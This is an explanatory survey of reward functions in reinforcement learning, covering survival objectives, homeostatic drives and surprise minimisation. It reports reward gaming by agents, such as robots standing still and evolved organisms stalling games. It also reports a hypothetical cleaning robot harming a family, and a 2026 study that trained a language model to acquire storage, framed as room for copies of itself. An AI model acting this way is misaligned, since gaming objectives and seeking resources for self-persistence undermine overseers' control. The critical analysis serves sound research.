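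Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Fewer sets had one as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function for a task in a known, finite environment, or determines that none exists.

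They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This result matters more for open-ended environments because the designer needs to know where the agent will end up, and that is hard to predict when the world keeps producing new situations. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this line of work to *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is never entering a place from which a robot couldn't return to its dock. A reward for the latest step can penalise such places only if the designer already knows which ones they are.

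### Several objectives in one number

Many goals combine conflicting objectives. Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighting excludes some reasonable compromises, and argue that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective instead of one total.

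Suppose the owner cares about apples and quiet for the neighbours. One policy scores 10 for apples and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If apples have weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the compromise always has a weighted total of 4, while the better extreme has at least 5. No choice of weights selects the compromise, even if the owner would hate a day without apples or a day without quiet.

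This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The designer could reward the robot at the end of each day with the lower of its two scores. The compromise would then get 4 and the extremes 0. If the owner cares only about long-run averages, alternating between the extremes gives 5 for apples and 5 for quiet, which beats the compromise on both. A strict order of priority, like that of the owner who would accept no risk of injury, is a harder case because it breaks continuity. Bowling and colleagues point out that any goal that needs several numbers must break at least one of their conditions. A defender of single rewards can then question whether anyone really holds such a goal. An owner who gave safety absolute priority would never switch the robot on, since even a careful robot might hurt somebody.

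Vamplew and colleagues make a more practical argument, that separate rewards help an agent adapt when its priorities change. From a reward of 3 alone, a robot can't distinguish 3 for apples collected in silence from 5 for apples minus 2 for noise. If the neighbours move away and noise stops mattering, it has to learn the value of everything again. A robot that tracked the two rewards separately could switch to a better policy almost at once, and an agent that runs for a long time in a changing world will need to do this often. An agent with a single reward could still observe apples and noise separately and learn to predict both. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it might develop such an internal structure, but think it more practical to build one in.

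### Values without a common scale

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and happiness are comparable at all. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be "greater". Anyone who writes down a reward function has in effect ruled out such cases. The three recommend that researchers know what they give up by using reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't reject reward itself.

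One answer is that an agent has to act anyway. If the robot can save either the crate or the nest but not both, a reward function that ranks them at least makes its behaviour predictable. If the owner would accept either choice, a reward that favours the nest leads to acceptable behaviour. But it still misrepresents the owner's preferences, because it implies that enough extra apples would make the crate the better choice. This starts to matter when the robot faces trade-offs that the owner never considered.

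Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look for the same failures in living things. They concede that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, as in theories of homeostatic reward, and an animal's current state can account for their changing importance. But they object that the body's variables have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep each one within bounds and has no reason to maximise it. They compare this to gathering food while keeping risk within a limit that allows survival.

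The robot with the 10% limit has a goal of this kind. Its best policy is to choose the near or far trees at random with equal probability, which yields 12.5 apples on average with a 10% risk of a breakdown. No penalty for breakdowns makes this the only best policy. If the penalty is less than 75 apples, the robot does best by always going far, and if it is more, by always staying near. At exactly 75, near, far and every mixture of the two score 5.

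A defender of a single reward number can reply that an animal either freezes or doesn't in each possible outcome, so a lethal limit applies to individual outcomes rather than to their average. A reward function can treat death as the loss of all future reward, which is compatible with the independence axiom. The objection succeeds only if the animal or its designer wants to keep the probability of death below a threshold, rather than weigh that probability against food.

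Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution as a whole violates completeness, because grass and grasshoppers each persist in their own niche and there is no fact about which is better. Survival and reproduction set a threshold to pass rather than a score to maximise. But no organism has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper, so the example doesn't show that any agent's preferences are incomplete. Hamidi and Deacon say they aren't contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms. Their point applies better to a designer who wants an open-ended process to produce many kinds of agent, and who would lose that variety by ranking them all on one scale.

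### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

None of these results refutes the stronger claim that rewards produce intelligence, because that claim needs only one goal that a reward can express. The best evidence in its favour is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues recount that earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them all from the one reward, and also found new opening sequences. However, these games have fixed rules and an exact test of success, and they can be restarted without limit.

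Outside games, the case rests mostly on argument. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism has some force, because a defender can always blame a failure on a poor environment or a weak algorithm. Testing the claim would require specifying the environment, the reward and the amount of experience in advance.

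Reasoning language models provide mixed evidence, because rewards improved them only after they had learned from human writing. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge can come before experience. For example, a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Human text might provide such knowledge to a language model, but in that case reward is not the only source of the model's intelligence.

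Other critics worry about what a reward-maximising agent would do. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that becomes perceptive and sociable because it is rewarded for cleanliness. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that the robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. People would have to supply constraints and revise them whenever a new child or pet joined the household. Vamplew and colleagues see the same danger in the pebble collector and prefer separate objectives for safety and ethics.

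These are strong objections to building such a robot, but a robot that outwitted a whole family would still be intelligent. Listing objectives separately instead of summing them into one reward doesn't remove the danger, because a designer can just as easily leave out the parakeet. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides based on the paper, includes a milder wording of the hypothesis, "Interaction + Goals are enough", which leaves open how to specify the goals.

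### The bet on experience

Silver and Sutton turned the hypothesis into a research programme in their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits because the most valuable discoveries lie beyond what people already know. In their view, the next agents should learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years instead of short conversations, and should act through more than text. The agents' rewards should come from measured consequences, such as a heart rate or an exam result, rather than from a person's guess about whether an action looks good.

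To address the problem of choosing one number, the essay suggests that a neural network could combine many such measurements into a reward, and that users' feedback could adjust the combination over time. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness might start with heart rate, sleep and steps, then change how much each one counts if the user reported feeling worse. This approach keeps the single reward while accepting much of what Vamplew and colleagues say about changing priorities, and people continue to supply part of the goal.

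Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In London, Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, whose stated mission is to create "a superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience". *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, put the company's value at $5.1 billion in April 2026 and described the $1.1 billion round as Europe's largest seed financing to date.

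In June, Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it named six more "cofounders", some of them from Google DeepMind. The company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.

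Investors have funded Ineffable to run a large test of the idea. The company had apparently not presented a trained agent or an experimental result by September 2026, so its funding is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. AlphaZero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. A superlearner would need a comparably reliable signal that it had discovered something worth knowing.

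## Rewarding an agent for staying alive

A *survival objective* is a training target that rewards or selects an agent for continuing to exist, function or hold resources. It is much easier to check whether an agent is still running than whether it has discovered something worth knowing. Survival also looks like a good target in a world without a fixed list of tasks, because an agent that has to keep itself going for years must find energy, avoid accidents and cope with whatever changes around it. What the agent learns depends heavily on how the designer scores death.

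### How death enters the return

Mathematically, death is a *terminal state*, after which no reward arrives. The return is the same as if the agent stayed forever in a state where the reward is 0 at every step. Death is therefore worth 0 unless the designer adds a penalty. When the orchard robot's battery died in the Q-learning example, the update used only the penalty of −10, because there was no next situation to value.

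The discount factor γ can also represent the risk of death. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, note that γ can be read as "a probability of living another step". If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at every step, it survives t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, which is the weight that γ = 0.99 gives to a reward t steps away. A robot that never breaks down but discounts at 0.99 therefore makes the same choices as one that runs this risk without discounting.

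This built-in risk is the same whatever the robot does, so lowering γ makes the robot short-sighted without making it careful. Real dangers add to this risk. If the robot discounts at 0.99 and also has a real 1% chance of breaking down at each step, the two factors multiply to about 0.98, and a reward of +1 per step adds up to an expected total of about 50 instead of 100.

A fixed γ also implies that the agent knows exactly how dangerous its world is. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1998 result by Sozou about agents that don't know the risk. Such an agent should average over the possible levels of risk. For one natural distribution with average risk k, a reward t steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 9% of its value, whereas a known risk of 1% would leave almost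 nothing. The uncertain agent gives distant rewards more weight because, if it is still alive after hundreds of steps, it is probably in one of the safer worlds. People, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly this way. Fedus and colleagues approximated the curve by training one neural network to estimate values for many discount factors at once.

### What a life is worth

Suppose the robot gets +1 for every step it stays alive, and γ = 0.99. An endless life is then worth

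1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Now offer the robot a one-off reward of 20 for stepping onto an old bridge that collapses with probability p. Stepping on is worth 20 + (1 − p) × 100 and staying away is worth 100, so the robot takes the chance only if p is below 20%. (If it has to get across alive to collect the 20, the limit is about 17%.)

The largest risk the robot will accept depends on the discount factor as well as the reward of +1 per step alive. At γ = 0.999, an endless life is worth 1,000, so the robot accepts a risk of death of at most 2% for the same 20 points. At γ = 0.9, an endless life is worth only 10, so the robot would accept certain death for 20 points.

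Designers often do the opposite and penalize the agent for each step so that it hurries. Suppose the robot receives −1 per step and +10 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, again with γ = 0.99. After discounting, the step penalties total about −39.5 and the goal reward is 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6, so completing the task has a return of about −33. Dying at once has a return of 0, so the robot does best to drive into the ditch immediately unless the penalty for death is more than about 33. The −10 penalty for a flat battery, which was enough to keep the robot going when apples were plentiful, would be too small here. Raising the goal reward above about 65 would also solve the problem.

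A designer who saw the robot in the ditch might change the −1 to +1. If reaching the goal ends the run, success is now worth about 39.5 + 6 = 45.5, but wandering around forever is worth 100, so the robot avoids the goal. Adding a constant to all rewards matters a great deal when an agent can end its own run, because longer runs collect the constant more times. If every run lasted forever, the constant would raise every policy's return by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

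### Robots that stand still or stop early

Both mistakes occur in real research. Several standard tests for simulated walking robots include a *survival bonus*, a fixed reward for each step on which the robot hasn't fallen over. In the Humanoid test the bonus is 5, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that its method produced robots that stood still for 1,000 steps. Learning to walk involves many early falls, and each fall forfeits the bonuses for later steps. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training. They also objected to earlier studies that had counted a score of 2,500 or 5,280 as success at walking, since a motionless robot easily passes 2,500.

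The bias can also be hidden in a learned reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called a discriminator scores how closely each action resembles an expert's, and a formula converts the score into a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines two common formulas. The first gives only positive rewards, so the agent may loop near the expert's path, collecting reward without finishing the task. With the second, all rewards are negative, so the agent tends to end the run early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

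Kostrikov and colleagues then replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave every action the same score. Even without demonstrations, a simulated hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach a robot not to fall. They propose learning a reward for the terminal state too, instead of leaving it at 0 by default. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, tests for this problem with two tiny tasks that differ only in whether the reward per step is +1 or −1. An algorithm with a hidden bias does well on one and badly on the other.

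A penalty for every step works well when the goal is to end the run. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty and applies survival statistics, which researchers use to estimate how long patients live, to the time a robot takes to reach a goal. Despite the title, "surviving" here means not having reached the goal yet, so a good policy keeps survival short. A simulated humanoid trained only for speed lunged at its target and fell over, so the method now requires the robot to stay at the goal for several steps.

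### Death in a theory of ideal agents

The clearest general results about reward and death concern AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could explain its experience, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it. Some of the programs never produce another observation, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1.

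Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent acts as if it had a 3% chance of never observing anything again. They prove that this is equivalent to adding a terminal state with value 0. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it when another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the same agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting slightly more than 1 from every reward in the first case would therefore make the agent seek death.

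Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, and this safeguard wouldn't rely on an explicit rule that the agent could get around. They accept that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to destroy itself. The agent would also be poor at its tasks, since it would work on them only until it found a way to destroy itself.

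Another of their theorems is about agents that must learn how dangerous the world is. The longer such an agent survives real risks, the more certain it becomes that there are none. Suppose a ditch destroys the robot on 10% of crossings, and the robot starts out thinking the ditch is equally likely to be that dangerous or harmless. After 20 safe crossings, it puts the probability that the ditch is harmless at 89%. Only about 122 out of 1,000 such robots would get that far, and all of them would be wrong to think the ditch is probably harmless. The evidence that could correct them is their own destruction, which they can't learn from. An agent that never takes a risky action doesn't get this misleading evidence, so it can go on expecting that jumping off a cliff would kill it.

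An orchard robot that learns without resets can't estimate fatal risks from its own experience, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as its designer or other robots' accidents.

Hutter is more cautious about the link with death in a more recent paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It could just as well represent ignorance, because some explanations stop making predictions. In their example, a safe action pays 1 per step, while a risky one has a 50% chance of ending everything each time and otherwise pays 2. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Under the death interpretation, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

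An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance might instead assume the lowest possible reward, which here is 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. If all rewards are negative, the same assumption removes the incentive to die, because the agent no longer assigns a reward of 0 to the missing probability. The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0. The choice between them matters less for a real robot, since its designer can directly specify the value of a breakdown.

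### Selecting for survival

A researcher can let agents die and see which remain, instead of rewarding survival. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, put small neural networks, which they call organisms, into a row of cells. At every step, each organism had some chance of copying itself, with random mutations, into a neighbouring cell if it was empty. Dead organisms disappeared. Organisms that lived longer left more copies, so lifespan acted as *fitness*, the measure by which an outer process selects agents.

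In the simplest test, an organism died when it let a pole fall off a moving cart. The first 200 organisms lived for about 100 steps on average. An organism that never dropped the pole appeared after the 300th, and its descendants soon filled all 32 cells. The experiment took about a minute on one processor core.

When Schmidgall and Hays converted Atari games in the same way, several populations survived by exploiting flaws in the games:

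- In Pong, where an organism died if its opponent scored, the population found a position in which it could hold its paddle still while the opponent returned the ball to the same spot forever.
- In Boxing, where one punch was fatal, organisms stood in a corner and jabbed continually. The computer opponent walked into the jabs, backed off and came back without ever throwing a punch.
- In Space Invaders, where destroying the last alien ends the game, organisms shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire.

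These are good solutions to the problem the organisms faced, but they are useless to anyone who wanted a strong Pong player, because winning shortens the game.

Schmidgall and Hays got more useful behaviour by adding hunger. An organism now had to earn energy regularly, for example by scoring points, or it died. The Pong population could no longer stall, and found a position from which it never lost a point and occasionally won one. In the tank game BattleZone, organisms without hunger avoided the enemy and drove around aimlessly, while hungry ones destroyed a median of 102 vehicles per game. Even with hunger, a robot arm that had to touch targets for energy found a shortcut, whirling around so fast that it swept through every possible target position. It moved carefully only after Schmidgall and Hays made movement use up energy.

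They describe all this as intelligent behaviour without reward or objectives. That is true of the organisms' learning rule, which contains no reward number, but people decided what counted as death and what supplied energy. Giving organisms energy for each destroyed tank sets much the same goal as giving them a reward for it. Selection by death was also vulnerable to luck. In a walking task with random actions, the population repeatedly crashed and sometimes went extinct, because each organism was tested over only one life. It stabilised when only 10% of copies mutated and copies could land in any cell.

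Success also stopped evolution, because once all 32 cells contained organisms that never died, no cell became free for a new copy. Once an agent has perfectly solved a survival objective, it has nothing further to learn from it. The environment has to keep producing new threats or shortages for the process to continue.

### A language model trained on the storage it gained

Several 2026 projects put language models under survival pressure. In *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent uses energy for every token it generates and stops when it runs out. Agents are instructed to maximise either their own energy or the group's. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can see their remaining energy and lifespan, and die when either reaches zero. In *OpenLife* (2026), each call to the model uses up part of an energy budget, and an agent that exhausts the budget counts as dead. A budget like this determines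 how long an agent runs, but it changes the policy only if somebody trains the model on the outcome.

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the outcomes of its own attempts. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model access to a simulated network of computers and had it look for storage space. In each round the model explored, listed strategies and wrote code, which a program then ran. If the model's available storage increased, the program kept the whole attempt as training data. Otherwise, it discarded the attempt. After about 4,500 examples, the team fine-tuned the original model to imitate the kept attempts, adding 500 examples of older text so that it wouldn't forget general skills. The fine-tuned model then took over the search. The researchers argue that data needs storage to persist, since an agent could use the space for copies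 of itself.

The experiment had three lineages of 13 versions each. Up to the fifth version, all three trained on all the data collected so far. After that, one lineage kept all its data, another kept only the latest three datasets, and the third kept the three datasets with the best results. The table gives the percentage of total storage that each freed in separate tests, averaged over three runs of 100 attempts.

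| Version | All data | Latest three datasets | Best three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 9 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| 13 | 16.6 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

The lineage that kept everything freed about five times as much storage at the end as at the start. The skill also carried over to a Windows-based system, where the lineage's last version freed 15.7%, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Training on self-generated attempts can clearly work when an outside measurement decides which attempts to keep, but Dodgson and colleagues claim much more than this.

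"Learning autonomous decision policies from success and failure in open-ended environments" states that learning takes place without reward, objective functions or external fitness criteria. But the prompt gives the model the goal of finding and freeing up space for future backups, and the storage gained then determines which attempts shape the next version, as a reward would. Imitating successes and ignoring failures is close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline. The paper calls storage a "reward signal" in one passage and denies that it is one in another.

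The agent's survival was probably not at stake either. No version of the model ceased to exist because it found too little storage. In the lineage with the best three datasets, performance fell from 10.5% to 5.8% at version 12, and the team trained version 13 anyway. When a model damaged its simulated network beyond use, the program supplied a new one. Training examples were kept or discarded based on their results, but the agent, like any other learner that gets a reset, could fail and continue.

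The most successful lineage made more than half of its total gain by version 2, after a single round of fine-tuning, and stayed at around 13% from version 3 to version 9. In that first round, the share of its code that ran without errors rose from 26% to 70%. In the lineage that later kept only recent data, neither this share nor the storage freed changed much in the first round. The early jump may therefore have come mostly from learning to write code that runs in this environment. The team didn't report a version trained on unselected attempts, which would have shown how much the selection contributed.

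The comparison between ways of keeping data is similarly weak because each recipe had only one lineage. At version 5, when all three lineages had followed the same recipe, they freed 12.8%, 6.2% and 8.9%, so chance alone had produced gaps nearly as large as most of the later ones. Dodgson and colleagues interpret two poor results in a row, at versions 12 and 13, as a sign that keeping only the best data makes a model's strategies break down. However, both versions trained on the same three datasets, so the second result is closer to a repeat of the first than to a further decline.

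They call the lineage with only recent data their breakthrough, and write that it supports indefinite improvement without people or a growing dataset. It reached over half the performance of the full-data lineage with about a quarter of the data. In the separate tests, though, it freed 8.7% at version 8 and 9.0% at version 13. The 11.3% at version 9 has a margin of error larger than the figure. The results from the data-gathering runs look better, rising from 8.9% to 12.0% over the same versions, but most of that rise came in the last two versions.

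In later versions of two lineages, code almost never worked on the first try during data gathering, even though more of the code ran overall. Dodgson and colleagues claim that the models learned to fail on purpose, and suggest that they were using error messages to explore. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to imitate faulty first drafts from their training data. Every example from a successful attempt got equal credit, including the faulty first draft. A flawless attempt produced three examples, while an attempt with errors and repairs produced more, so the models saw more examples from attempts with faulty drafts.

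As the models improved, they became less varied, because new strategies appeared only occasionally and far more merged or disappeared. Training on successes alone had similarly narrowed the range of solutions in the mathematics experiments. The models had become better at a single task, and people had chosen that task and kept supplying the environment. On a standard programming test, the final versions solved 74% to 76% of problems at the first attempt, slightly below the original model's 78%.

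## Keeping an internal state in range and avoiding surprise

An agent that can learn only from its own death gets that signal too late to use it. Animals get earlier warnings, such as hunger, which starts long before starvation. A designer can give an artificial agent similar warnings by rewarding it for keeping its internal state in a safe range or its surroundings predictable.

### Hunger as a reward function

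*Homeostasis* is the process by which living things hold variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. Each internal variable has an ideal value, its *set point*. The *drive* D is a number that is lowest at the set point and grows as the internal state moves away from it. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

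reward = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose D is the squared distance from a set point of 100, and a meal raises the animal's energy level by 20.

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | +1,200 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 400 | −400 |

The same meal is valuable to a hungry animal, worthless to one that is nearly full and harmful to one that is full. A fixed reward of +1 per apple doesn't reflect these differences.

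This drive also makes the animal cautious. At level 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 gives a reward of 1,200, while a coin toss between no meal and a meal of 40 gives only 800 on average. To combine several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each need's distance from its set point to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, the guaranteed meal still gives 1,200 to an animal with no other need, but only about 610 to one whose water level is also 40 below its set point. Real animals show a similar effect. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

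### Why chasing the reward keeps the state stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted drive. The rewards are differences between successive drives, so most terms cancel when they are added up:

sum of discounted rewards = D(start) − (1 − γ) × (sum of discounted future drives)

The agent can't change its starting drive, so it can only get more reward by reducing its future drive. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an animal is at level 60. If it eats two meals of 20 in a row, its return is 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560. If it waits one step before eating them, its return is 1,404. Without discounting, both plans would return 1,600, and the animal would have no reason to eat sooner. Discounting also prevents the animal from gaining by making itself hungry and then eating, because the penalty comes before the reward.

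The learner can act before a disturbance occurs. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduced the total deviation from normal temperature.

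The reward can also come before digestion, if the animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive. A wrong estimate could explain why animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

To test whether an agent could learn about danger without reaching it, Keramati and Gutkin simulated one that could raise or lower its internal state by one unit at a time. It started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge, and in a million steps it was never more than 40 units away. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely by chance, and the penalty for each wrong step makes the agent less likely to take another. But this agent could always move back toward its set point, whereas an orchard robot far from its dock loses charge whichever way it drives.

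The proof also doesn't cover death, because it applies only to paths that end at the set point. A robot is penalized as its battery runs down, but not for falling into a ditch with a full battery. If the fall ends the run, its return is 0. Staying alive returns slightly less than 0, because every trip uses charge and the later reward for recharging is discounted. At γ = 0.9, a trip that takes the battery from 100 to 80 and back returns −400 + 0.9 × 400 = −40. So the designer has to set a value for death, for example by treating a wrecked robot as having a very large drive.

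### Bodies that run down

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that the agent in the original model only has to reach its set point once, because its internal state stays the same when it does nothing. They gave their agent a body that constantly runs down and gets tired, so it has to keep finding resources, resting and sleeping. They defined reward as the rate at which drive falls, and the equivalence between reward and stability still held. One neural network learned how the body responded to actions, and another estimated future deviation. After training, the agent predicted less deviation near the resource it needed.

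In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) ran a similar agent with two resources for up to 14,000 steps. It learned to walk directly between them and kept its stores of both near their set points. Early in training, though, the stores fell below zero and the agent carried on, where an animal would have died.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes how other researchers have used deep neural networks to extend the method to camera images and continuous movement. In one simulation, the agent learned to move its whole body because it had to reach food, without being rewarded for the movement itself. Another design has a separate learner for each need, and the learners compete to choose the next action. This seems to work better in complex environments.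 The method has also run on real-world systems.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, connected the needs of two agents. One agent had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner who could not get any. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row. Agents that looked after only their own energy rarely shared, and being able to see the partner's energy level made no difference. Sharing appeared when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the food holder's own:

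D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

An agent that had this combined drive and could see its partner's state passed food more often when the partner needed it. In a harder version, the food holder first learned how its own expressions reflected its energy, then had to infer its partner's need from the partner's outward expression. The pair lasted about 350 steps when the food holder could only perceive the need, about 2,150 with only the combined drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both.

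The selfish agents let their partners starve even though this ended their own runs too. This makes sense under their reward, which gives a well-fed agent nothing extra for a longer run. The researchers had written the partner's need into the sharing agents' reward, so those agents did not discover generosity by themselves.

### Who chooses the set points

Yoshida and colleagues write that homeostatic agents can learn to meet several needs without a reward system defined outside their bodies. The reward does depend on the agent's own state, but people choose which variables matter, where the set points are and how steeply drive rises, whereas in animals these evolved. In the 2024 simulation, for example, the researchers fixed the two set points at 1 and 2.

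The choice determines what the agent does. If a full battery is the orchard robot's only need, the best policy is to drive to the dock and stay there. Adding a set point for a basket that people empty every evening would make it go out to pick apples. This is a task reward in another form, but it has one advantage over +1 per apple, because the robot stops when the basket is full. Hamidi and Deacon objected that animals keep their internal variables within bounds instead of maximising them. A drive can represent that, even though the agent still maximises a sum of rewards.

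Letting the set points move would make the agent less dependent on its designer's first guess, but it has risks. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that set points that adapt to experience could help explain drug addiction and obesity. An agent that could adjust its own set points freely might also lower them to match its current state, which would remove the drive without meeting the need.

### From drive to surprise

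In information theory, the *surprise* of a state is −log p, where p is the probability of being in that state. With natural logarithms, a state with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so being on land is both surprising and dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive, D, and surprise are equivalent if the probability of finding an organism in an internal state is proportional to e^(−D).

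This links their theory to the *free energy principle* of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that living things persist by minimising surprise. An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every hidden cause that could have produced what it senses. Friston's theory therefore uses a quantity that it can calculate:

free energy = surprise + divergence

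The divergence measures how far the organism's beliefs about the hidden causes are from the best possible beliefs given what it senses. As *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) explains, the divergence can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can reduce its free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting so that its sensations match its expectations. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), it chooses these actions by minimising the free energy it expects in the future.

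### Learning to keep the world predictable

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested a simpler form of the idea with ordinary reinforcement learning. SMiRL stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", and its reward is

r = log p(s)

where s is the new state and p is a model of the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. A familiar state has a higher reward than a strange one. Training repeats these steps:

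1. At the start of an episode, the agent begins with an empty record of visited states.
2. It acts, and the program scores the new state with the current model.
3. The program adds the state to the record and refits the model.
4. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm updates the policy.

The model can be very simple. For Tetris, it can record how often each square has been filled and treat the squares as independent. The policy receives the model's numbers and the step count along with the current state. This solves the memory problem that arises when a reward depends on the past, and it lets the agent learn that a surprising action now can make later states more familiar. In an example from Berseth and colleagues, a robot has unfamiliar experiences while building a shelter, but afterwards the weather no longer surprises it.

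The SMiRL paper compared its method with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. None of the three received the game's score or any other task reward.

| Test | SMiRL | Novelty-seeking methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Near-perfect play without deaths, as good as an agent trained on the true reward | Made ever more varied patterns of blocks, and scores got worse |
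| Doom, a shooting game | Learned to dodge fireballs | Got worse over time |
| Simulated humanoid | Braced itself at a cliff edge and stayed on a pedestal while objects hit it | Jumped off the cliff and the pedestal |

In Tetris, clearing rows keeps the board familiar, because nearly empty boards look much the same while crowded ones can take many forms. Added to a task reward, the method also helped a humanoid learn to walk faster and with fewer falls.

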